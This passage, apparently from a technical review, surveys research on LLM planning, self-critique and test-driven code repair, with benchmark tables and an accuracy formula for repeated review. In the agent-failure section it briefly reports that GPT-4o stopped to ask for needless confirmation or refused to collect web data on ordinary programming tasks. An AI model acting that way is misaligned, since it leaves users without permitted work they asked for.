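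*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) later tested models without tools on 360 newly generated, much harder problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision of the paper, solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

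When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's reasoning often identified a familiar domain from its structure alone, so earlier exposure may have helped. But this happened in only four of the eight domains, and in the other four Gemini solved almost as many problems as it had with the original names.

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan at all. The argument for an external checker still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 original problems.

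### Where agents fail

Lu, Li and Huo's *Exploring Autonomous Agents: A Closer Look at Why They Fail When Completing Tasks* (August 2025) examined how often bad plans cause ordinary programming tasks to fail, which planning puzzles do not measure. It used 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling, excluding any that seemed too hard for every agent, and ran three agent frameworks on each task with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

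The frameworks resemble the three designs. TaskWeaver plans first, then writes code for each step and returns the results to the planner. MetaGPT passes work through a fixed sequence of stages, and AutoGen has several copies of the model choose the next step through conversation. With GPT-4o, TaskWeaver completed 50% of the tasks, MetaGPT 47% and AutoGen 38%. With GPT-4o mini, TaskWeaver completed 59% and the other two 50% each. There were 34 tasks, so a gap of nine points is three tasks, and these scores do not show which design is best.

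The smaller model did better partly because GPT-4o sometimes made a sound plan and then stopped to ask for needless confirmation or refused to collect web data. More rounds helped up to a point. TaskWeaver solved nothing in its first two rounds, improved quickly between the third and tenth, and gained little afterwards.

Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and sorted the failures into 19 causes across three phases:

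| Phase | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Planning | Illogical steps, repetition of a failed step, or steps the agent could not carry out |
| Execution | Unused tools, faulty code, or missing packages and files |
| Final response | Lost context, the wrong output format, or no answer before the round limit |

One agent ran into the stray-space problem described earlier. After the column name failed, it tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it ran out of rounds. Lu, Li and Huo classify this failure under the final response phase, although it began with a bad column name and continued because the agent did not replan well. The phases therefore show where a failure surfaced, which may not be where it started, so counting failures by phase could understate the role of planning. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and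 Code Generation* (2026) addresses this problem by supplying reference steps that graders can use to judge an agent's plan separately from its code.

### Adding and removing the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured what planning contributes more directly, by changing only the plan in 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. SWE-agent's instructions normally recommend four phases: explore the code, reproduce the bug, repair it, and validate the repair. The designers chose this sequence, but the scaffold does not enforce it, so the model may ignore it.

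The team scored how closely each run followed the plan:

$$PC=(PPC\cdot POC\cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

PPC is the share of planned phases that occurred, and POC is the share that first occurred in the right order. PPF falls if the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that completes all four phases but reproduces the bug before exploring the code scores 1 on PPC, 0.75 on POC and 1 on PPF, for an overall score of about 0.91.

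Agents generally followed the plan more closely in runs that solved the issue. That alone doesn't show that following the plan helps, since easy issues may be easier to handle in an orderly way. But deleting the plan lowered the success rate, and repeating it every five steps raised it. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Even sensible additions, such as running the existing tests at the start, could hurt performance when they conflicted with how the model had learned to work.

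The quality of a plan can matter more than whether the agent has one. *DCAS* (2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 42.8% of issues without a planning step and 48.2% after writing its own plan. With a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved about 15 percentage points more than with no plan. Some of that larger gain may come from the plan including the stronger model's diagnosis of the bug.

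*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that planning helps a weaker model find the right file. Without planning, the share of Nemotron-3 30B's failures that occurred before it found the right file rose from 56.3% to 73.8%, apparently because it gave up too early. Two larger models usually found the right lines but then wrote a bad repair, and a general instruction to plan is less likely to prevent that mistake.

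For the newest models, the benefit of a separate planning step is less clear. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with instructions either to plan first or simply to solve the task, and the results were mixed. *PAUSE* (2026), which inserts a plan before an agent's first code edit, found that removing explicit reasoning left the overall success rate similar but changed which tasks succeeded. According to *RigorBench* (2026), coding agents rarely write a separate plan unless told to, and often start coding right after reading the task. They may still be planning, since a reasoning model can work out its next steps in the text it generates before each action.

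## Self-critique without outside evidence

A model with a good plan can still write incorrect code, so the 2023 proposal also relied on the model to find and fix its own mistakes. AutoGPT had GPT-4 criticise its own commands without any error messages or test results. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this kind of self-critique improves a model's work.

### The Self-Refine cycle

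*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method, which uses one model with three prompts. The first asks for an answer, the second shows the model its answer and asks for feedback, and the third asks for a new version based on that feedback. The scaffold repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback contains a stop signal, up to a maximum of four rounds. Each revision prompt also includes the earlier versions and the feedback on them, to help the model avoid repeating a mistake.

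In one example, the model's program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the next version uses. Worked examples in the prompts steer the model towards feedback like this, which identifies the faulty part and proposes a specific change.

Madaan and colleagues tried the cycle on seven tasks. These are the scores for GPT-4, in per cent:

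| Task | Single pass | Self-Refine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing text that includes given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |

These scores measure different things. For sentiment, conversation and acronyms, a judge, either a person or GPT-4 itself, picked the better of the two versions. In conversation, GPT-4's revised replies won about three quarters of the comparisons. For readability, GPT-4 estimated how many variables had suitable names. On the maths problems, which have definite answers, the cycle added only 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that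 "everything looks good". The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

ChatGPT's score on making code faster rose from 23.9% to 27.5% with self-critique. It reached 24.8% when it revised its code without any feedback, and 26.0% with a generic instruction to improve efficiency. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from rewriting the program alone.

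The large gain on the last task in the table seems to come from a poor first prompt. The model had to use all 20 to 30 concepts it was given, but the original prompt did not clearly say so, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, added an explicit request to include all the concepts, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in a single call, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after seven calls. Running the Self-Refine cycle on these better first answers lowered coverage to 75.1%.

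### Is checking easier than writing?

Much of the optimism about self-critique rests on an argument from the theory of computation. For many problems, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network with a fixed number of colours so that no two connected points share a colour. A checker only has to look at each connection once, but nobody knows a method that finds a valid colouring quickly for every network. So a model that often fails to find solutions might still be good at recognising them.

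Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reply that this argument assumes the model carries out the check. If it mostly produces text that resembles its training data, the difficulty of the problem matters little, and checking may be as unreliable as solving.

A model may also miss an error in review because of the same misconception that caused it. Suppose a model treats Python's `range(1, 10)` as including 10. It will write a loop that stops too early, and will probably misread the loop in the same way when reviewing it. Printing the numbers would expose the error immediately. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of feedback methods, supports this concern. Self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and a model's own feedback cannot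 supply a fact the model lacks.

Other mistakes are slips that a model can catch by checking its answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it noticed the double discount and corrected the total to $24. In another example, it correctly calculated that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. But when asked to find problems with that answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the answer to a wrong one.

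### When a review raises accuracy

Whether reviews help overall depends on how many wrong answers they fix and how many right answers they spoil. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review. Let c be the probability that a right answer survives, and s the probability that the model corrects a wrong one. Accuracy after one review is then

$$a' = ac + (1-a)s$$

The review helps if it gains more than it loses, which means (1 − a)s must exceed a(1 − c).

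Suppose a model starts with 67% of its answers right, and each review keeps 90% of the right answers and corrects 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the first review changes 67 of the 670 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 33 of the 330 wrong ones, leaving 636 right. Accuracy falls from 67% to 63.6%, and a second review lowers it to about 60.9%.

To find where this ends, set a′ equal to a and solve for a:

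$$a^* = \frac{s}{1-c+s}$$

In the example, this limit is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.5. As long as c is larger than s, each round moves accuracy closer to the limit, multiplying the remaining distance by c − s, here 0.8. The starting point affects only whether accuracy rises or falls, so a model that began with 30% right would rise towards the same 50%.

The higher a model's initial accuracy, therefore, the larger the share of its wrong answers it has to correct to break even. With c at 0.9, a model that starts at 67% has to correct about 20% of them. A model that starts at 95% can't break even, because it would change 9.5% of all its answers from right to wrong and has only 5% left to correct.

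Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the formula for one review in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and measured both probabilities. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, along with the limit that follows from the formula. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Before | After | Right answers kept (c) | Wrong answers corrected (s) | Limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
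| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88.2 |

Review moves GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo toward almost the same level of performance. It helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which started below that level, and hurt GPT-4 Turbo, which started above it.

A stricter prompt can make a model fix more of its wrong answers, but also abandon more of its right ones. When told to look for errors, Llama 3 8B corrected 48.7% of its wrong answers, up from 29.3%, but kept only 67.8% of its right answers, down from 90.9%, averaged over three datasets. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effect. Only further training raised both rates.

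The same team extended the formula to repeated reviews in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). The extended version assumes that c and s stay constant and that the model is given only its latest answer. Its predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of review by eight models on eight datasets. The prompt in these tests only repeated the question and did not ask for a written critique. The results may not carry over to Self-Refine, which keeps the whole history in the prompt.

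The formula also gives the result for a perfect checker that never lets the model change a right answer. Then c is 1, and accuracy after t rounds is

$$a_t = 1-(1-s)^t(1-a_0)$$

This rises towards 100% for any s above zero. The model in the example would go from 67% to 70.3% after one round and 73.3% after two, though it would still be just as poor at correcting mistakes.

### Using the right answers to decide when to stop

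Huang and colleagues showed that some early successes depended on access to the correct answers. In those studies, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could not go on to change a correct answer. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask the model. In multiple-choice tests, the method can reward guessing, because, as Stechly and colleagues point out, a program that never repeats an answer will eventually pick the right option.

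Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this rule. Without it, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, deciding for itself whether to change anything. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with up to two rounds of correction.

| Model and test | Single pass | Stops at the correct answer | Model decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
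| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The GPT-4 tests used 200 questions each, or 100 for HotpotQA, so a two-point drop on a 200-question test is four questions and could be chance. The GPT-3.5 results come from the full sets of more than 1,200 questions. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, may have happened because the wrong options are often related to the question, and asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

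The wording of the review request affected GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K, but accuracy fell with each of three different prompts, from 91.5% before review to between 88.0% and 91.0% after. None of the prompts presumed that the answer was wrong.

The same paper tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, compared with 76.7% for one copy answering once. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of debate to combining several answers.

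### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested the claim that checking is easier more directly, using problems whose answers a short program can check with certainty. These were Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24; graph colouring; and Blocksworld planning puzzles, both in their normal form and with misleading names.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it and explained any errors in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 approved the solution, the scaffold submitted it. Otherwise, the scaffold added the criticism and all earlier attempts to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a reliable program checked the solution instead, and either reported only that it was wrong or also identified the first error. A final version gave no criticism and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.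 Each figure is the percentage of 100 problems solved.

| Problem | Single pass | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports "wrong" | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four problems. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, then wrote worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76.4%. Its written criticisms often mentioned connections that were not in the graph. Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check, so this result is strong evidence against the argument from computation theory,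 at least for GPT-4.

In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes rejected expressions that it had correctly calculated as 24. Given expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value correctly in 81.6% of cases but approved only 79.1% of them as solutions.

Blocksworld is the exception, and it shows that self-critique could help GPT-4 even on a planning problem. GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15.5% of valid plans there, and its initial accuracy of 40% left many errors to correct, so the result fits the formula.

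Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters much less than having a reliable checker and enough attempts. Their results support this on three problems, but on Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Specific criticism can therefore help when it is correct.

A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar verdict about the wider literature. According to Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, they found no earlier work that demonstrated successful self-correction with feedback from a prompted model, except in tasks unusually well suited to it. They also argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had led researchers to overstate the benefits, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

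### Later models

More recent results are less consistently negative. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods across models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-Refine raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH (a harder maths set) and 22.1 on GPQA (difficult science questions).

Some of the GPQA gain may come from repairing badly formatted answers, because the models scored only 18.6% before correction, less than random guessing would achieve on four-option questions. Each dataset had only about 100 questions. On GSM8K, a single pass with written-out reasoning scored 92.0%, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7%. Results also depended on the method. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a simple critique-and-improve method lowered the score by 5.3 points, while one in which the model writes and answers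 its own checking questions raised it by 4.3 points. DeepSeek-V3, which already had some self-checking from its training, gained little overall.

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models to see which tasks benefit from self-critique. Their clearest case was SAT, where the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that a logical formula holds. As with graph colouring, solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. The model saw only the problem and its previous answer, then wrote a revised answer.

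| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Multiple-choice reasoning, first answer | Multiple-choice reasoning, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

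The two rates in the formula explain much of this difference. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its right answers and corrected about 74% of its wrong ones. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, it kept only 62% and corrected about 20%. Across the 2026 models, easy checking seems to help, as the optimists expected. GPT-4's failure on graph colouring did not reflect a permanent limit of language models, although SAT is a different problem and the two experiments are not directly comparable.

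Checking may not have produced the whole gain. The revision gave each model a second chance at the problem, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with another use of the same computing time. They also did not test the models on writing code. A tendency to revise can also do harm. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

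### Acting on correct criticism

A model can also receive accurate criticism and fail to use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by having a program write the criticism. Nineteen models had to write texts that met strict rules, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

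Average success across the three task types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8% and Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, averaged 56.0%. The gaps remained when different models revised the same first draft. On the exact-length task, Llama 3.1 8B beat three other small models by at least 42.5 points in every such comparison.

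Some models barely responded to the instructions. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged whether the program's instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty. Failed runs often produced an exact copy of an earlier text. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often models escaped these repetitions, but it did not reliably help them finish the task.

Better criticism would therefore not be enough for the older and smaller models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 satisfied the rules at least 98.8% of the time on each type of task. If such a model fails to correct itself on a similar task, the more likely cause is that it did not find the error.

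### A fresh session or a different reviewer

Models sometimes miss an error because the text is their own. Song reports that Tsui (2026) calls this the "self-correction blind spot". Tsui presented identical errors either as the model's own output or as text from someone else. On average, 14 open-source models without special reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors in outside text. In the `range` example, by contrast, the model would misread the code no matter who had written it.

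One possible remedy is to start a new session, where the model sees the finished text but not the conversation that led to it. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, documents and scripts, each with five planted errors. A single review found 28.3% of the errors in the original session and 27.1% in a fresh one. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, so its combined score was slightly higher (28.6, against 27.1 for the original session), but the difference was not statistically significant.

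An earlier version of Song's paper claimed a clear advantage for the fresh session. Song withdrew that claim after finding that one of the original-session runs had unreliable records and that the fresh session had come first in only one run out of three. Its advantage over reviewing twice in the same session, which scored 21.7, held up. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment doesn't measure how well a fresh session catches the mistakes a model makes naturally. Any misconception the model learned in training would remain in a fresh session, which removes only the earlier conversation.

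A different model might not share that misconception. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 recent competition problems of medium or high difficulty. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer that could not run anything read it and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Cost per problem |
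|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 solved 15 more problems after reviewing its own work without any test results. It probably detected real errors, because ignoring the draft and starting over should have given it about 71.6% again. This is good evidence that self-critique can work on programs, at least for a recent model that also reasons at length before it answers.

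But using a different reviewer did not always help. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 of the 106 correct ones and repaired only three of the ten faulty ones. Claude also repaired three when it reviewed its own work, but it broke only three. As in the formula, when most first drafts are correct, a reviewer has few programs to repair and many it could break. Claude Opus 4.7 working alone solved more problems than either reviewed version of GPT-5.5's work, at a lower cost.

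## Repairing programs with test results

The reviewers in the last experiment could read a program but not run it. Running it produces execution feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, which can expose a mistake the model would miss no matter how many times it reread its code.

### One repair round

In a repair round, the scaffold runs the program and captures any error. It then sends the model the task, the failed program and the error. The model writes a new version, sometimes after explaining what went wrong, and the scaffold runs it.

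Problem 135 in HumanEval, `can_arrange`, makes a short example. The function receives a list of numbers and must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Python counts positions from 0. Suppose the model first writes this:

```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
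    return -1
```

One of the tests is `assert can_arrange([3, 1, 4, 2]) == 3`. The list drops at positions 1 and 3, and the program returns 1. The scaffold reports that the test expected 3 and got 1. The model explains that its loop runs from left to right and stops at the first drop, while the task asks for the last. It changes the second line so that the loop starts at the end:

```python
    for i in range(len(arr) - 1, 0, -1):
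```

The scaffold reruns the test, the program returns 3, and the loop ends. A test on the list `[1, 2, 4, 3, 5]` would have missed this bug, because that list has only one drop and both versions return 3.

### Why tests protect correct programs

A complete test suite, which every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails, acts as the perfect checker in the self-critique formula. The scaffold stops as soon as a program passes, so it never revises a correct program and accuracy can't fall. Even a model that repairs one failure in fifty raises accuracy a little, and failed repairs waste only computing time. But real test suites are rarely complete, and the guarantee weakens as they get worse.

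### Self-Debug: how much the test results add

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this cycle on GPT-4 and three other models, with up to ten rounds per problem. It used two sets of Python tasks with tests. MBPP has 500 short problems with three tests each. The prompt includes one test, and the other two stay hidden for grading. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, with ten tests each, all visible to the model.

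The team also varied how much the model learned after a failure. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent:

| Feedback | MBPP | TransCoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (first program) | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4's own verdict, without running the code | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Right or wrong, using the tests | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Full test results | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| Full test results and GPT-4's explanation of the code | 80.4 | 90.4 |

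On TransCoder, GPT-4 gained about one point from judging its own code and 13 points from the full test results with an explanation. Knowing which test failed, and how, helped much more there than knowing only that something had failed. Many of the bugs came from differences between C++ and Python that are easy to miss when reading the code but obvious in its output. On MBPP, GPT-4 made almost half of its gain without running any code. Judging its own code was riskier for Codex, an older OpenAI model for code. Its MBPP score fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged its programs right or wrong, but rose to 69.4% with test results.

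The gain on MBPP is smaller than the gain on TransCoder, but it is better evidence of real repair because two of the three MBPP tests were hidden from the model. On TransCoder, the same ten tests were used to guide the repairs and to grade them. Most successful repairs on either dataset took at most three rounds.

### Repair curves for newer models

In the April preprint *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran a plain version of the loop on seven later models. Each model made a first attempt at each problem and then had up to four repair rounds. The repair prompt contained the task, the previous program and the error message. The problems were the 164 in HumanEval and 257 from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The table gives the cumulative percentage solved after each round.

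| Model | HumanEval: first | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | MBPP: first | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
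| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two rounds produced at least three quarters of each gain.

The gains shrink faster than they would at a constant repair rate. Llama 3.1 8B failed 54 HumanEval problems at first and repaired 10 of them, or 19%, in the first round. It then repaired 4 of the remaining 44, 1 of 40 and 1 of 39. At a steady 19%, it would have had about 24 failures left after four rounds, but it had 38. The model fixes the easy bugs first, and later rounds mostly return to problems it can't solve. On one problem, it produced a wrong output in all five attempts. On another, Llama 4 Maverick first produced a wrong output,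 then used an undefined name, then produced wrong outputs again, and finally wrote a program that never finished. Arimbur notes that Olausson and colleagues had described this kind of thrashing in earlier models.

Repair rates also depended on the type of error. Models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the program refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. Most first-attempt failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong output, and models repaired only about 45% of these on HumanEval and 63% on MBPP. A name error identifies the missing name, while a wrong output shows only that the logic is faulty somewhere.

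Models gained more from repair when prompted to work out what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it. With this prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's gain over two rounds rose from 6.7 to 12.2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 9.8 to 11.6. Some of the 70B model's increase may be noise, since its first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across these runs.

### What these gains measure

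Arimbur's scores overstate how well the models repair faulty logic because the tests that graded the programs also supplied the error messages. A score of 96% means that Gemini 2.5 Flash could satisfy nearly all the tests after seeing some of them fail. A model can fit its program to tests it has seen and still get other inputs wrong.

The tests can also fill gaps in the task description. Arimbur's first prompt gave only the function's opening line and description, whereas the Self-Debug prompt for MBPP included a test. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that more than 10% of the faulty first programs on MBPP needed only a different order or type of arguments. Such a program is easy to correct once an error message shows the expected form of the input or output. This may partly explain why the gains were so much larger on MBPP than on HumanEval, where most descriptions already include examples.

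The other problem is formatting. Arimbur's scaffold had to extract the program from each reply, and long written reasoning sometimes got mixed into the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore started at 73.2% on HumanEval, below the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, and then showed the largest gain of all. Qwen3 32B gives a cleaner comparison, because Arimbur ran it both ways:

| Qwen3 32B on HumanEval | First attempt | After repair | Gain |
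|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning mode off | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 points |
| Reasoning mode on | 75.0% | 89.0% | 14.0 points |

With reasoning on, the model gained almost three times as much but still finished lower. Much of the extra gain came from recovering from faults that a better extraction program would have prevented. The same may be true of a trial on 50 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, but Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, solved 10% at the first attempt. Flash's first programs may have failed because they didn't read input and print output in the format the problems required.

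Stray text and cut-off programs probably also explain some of the high repair rates for syntax and name errors, since they cause those errors. The 45% repair rate for wrong outputs on HumanEval therefore better shows how well these models repair logic, though still on tests they have seen.

### Reflexion: when GPT-4 writes the tests

Developers often ask for code before anyone has written tests for it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 writes its own tests, up to six per problem. The scaffold runs the program on these tests. If the program fails, GPT-4 writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes it in the next prompt. Once a program passes, the scaffold submits it, and hidden tests determine the score.

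| Task set | GPT-4, single pass | Reflexion |
|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The HumanEval result became well known, but on MBPP in Python the loop did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to weak tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The scaffold submitted these wrong programs without further repair.

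That better explains why the loop didn't raise the score than why the score fell below the baseline. A wrong first program that passes the tests scores the same as it would without the loop. Unless the two scores come from different first drafts, the loop can only do worse than the baseline by turning correct programs into wrong ones. Wrong tests can cause this, and the paper's figures suggest they were common. Of the programs that failed GPT-4's tests, 59% were correct on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues considered rejecting a correct program safer than accepting a wrong one. They reasoned that the model may notice that the test is wrong and keep its code, but on MBPP it apparently didn't do so often enough.

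Reflexion also reports results on the 50 Rust problems with parts of the system removed. Without tests, the model had no signal to stop and kept editing, and its score fell from 60% to 52%. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. With both, it scored 68%. Each of these differences is only four problems, so the ablation supports the design only weakly. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

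### How wrong tests mislead the loop

The clearest comparison of given and self-written tests comes from Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They criticise Reflexion for checking programs against hidden tests before repair, which would prevent repair from breaking correct ones. Such a check seems inconsistent with the drop in Reflexion's score on MBPP. In their experiment, each of four models repaired its programs once with the benchmark's tests and once with ten tests it had written. The table shows HumanEval scores after two rounds of repair in which the model saw the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test.

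| Model | First program | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests | Own test suites with no errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 87.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 44.5% |

All four models improved when they used the benchmark's tests and got worse when they used tests they had written. The models chose inputs well but often miscalculated the expected output. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but a single wrong one makes a correct program fail, and only 59% of its test suites had no errors. That share fell to 48% when GPT-4o wrote more tests (20 per problem).

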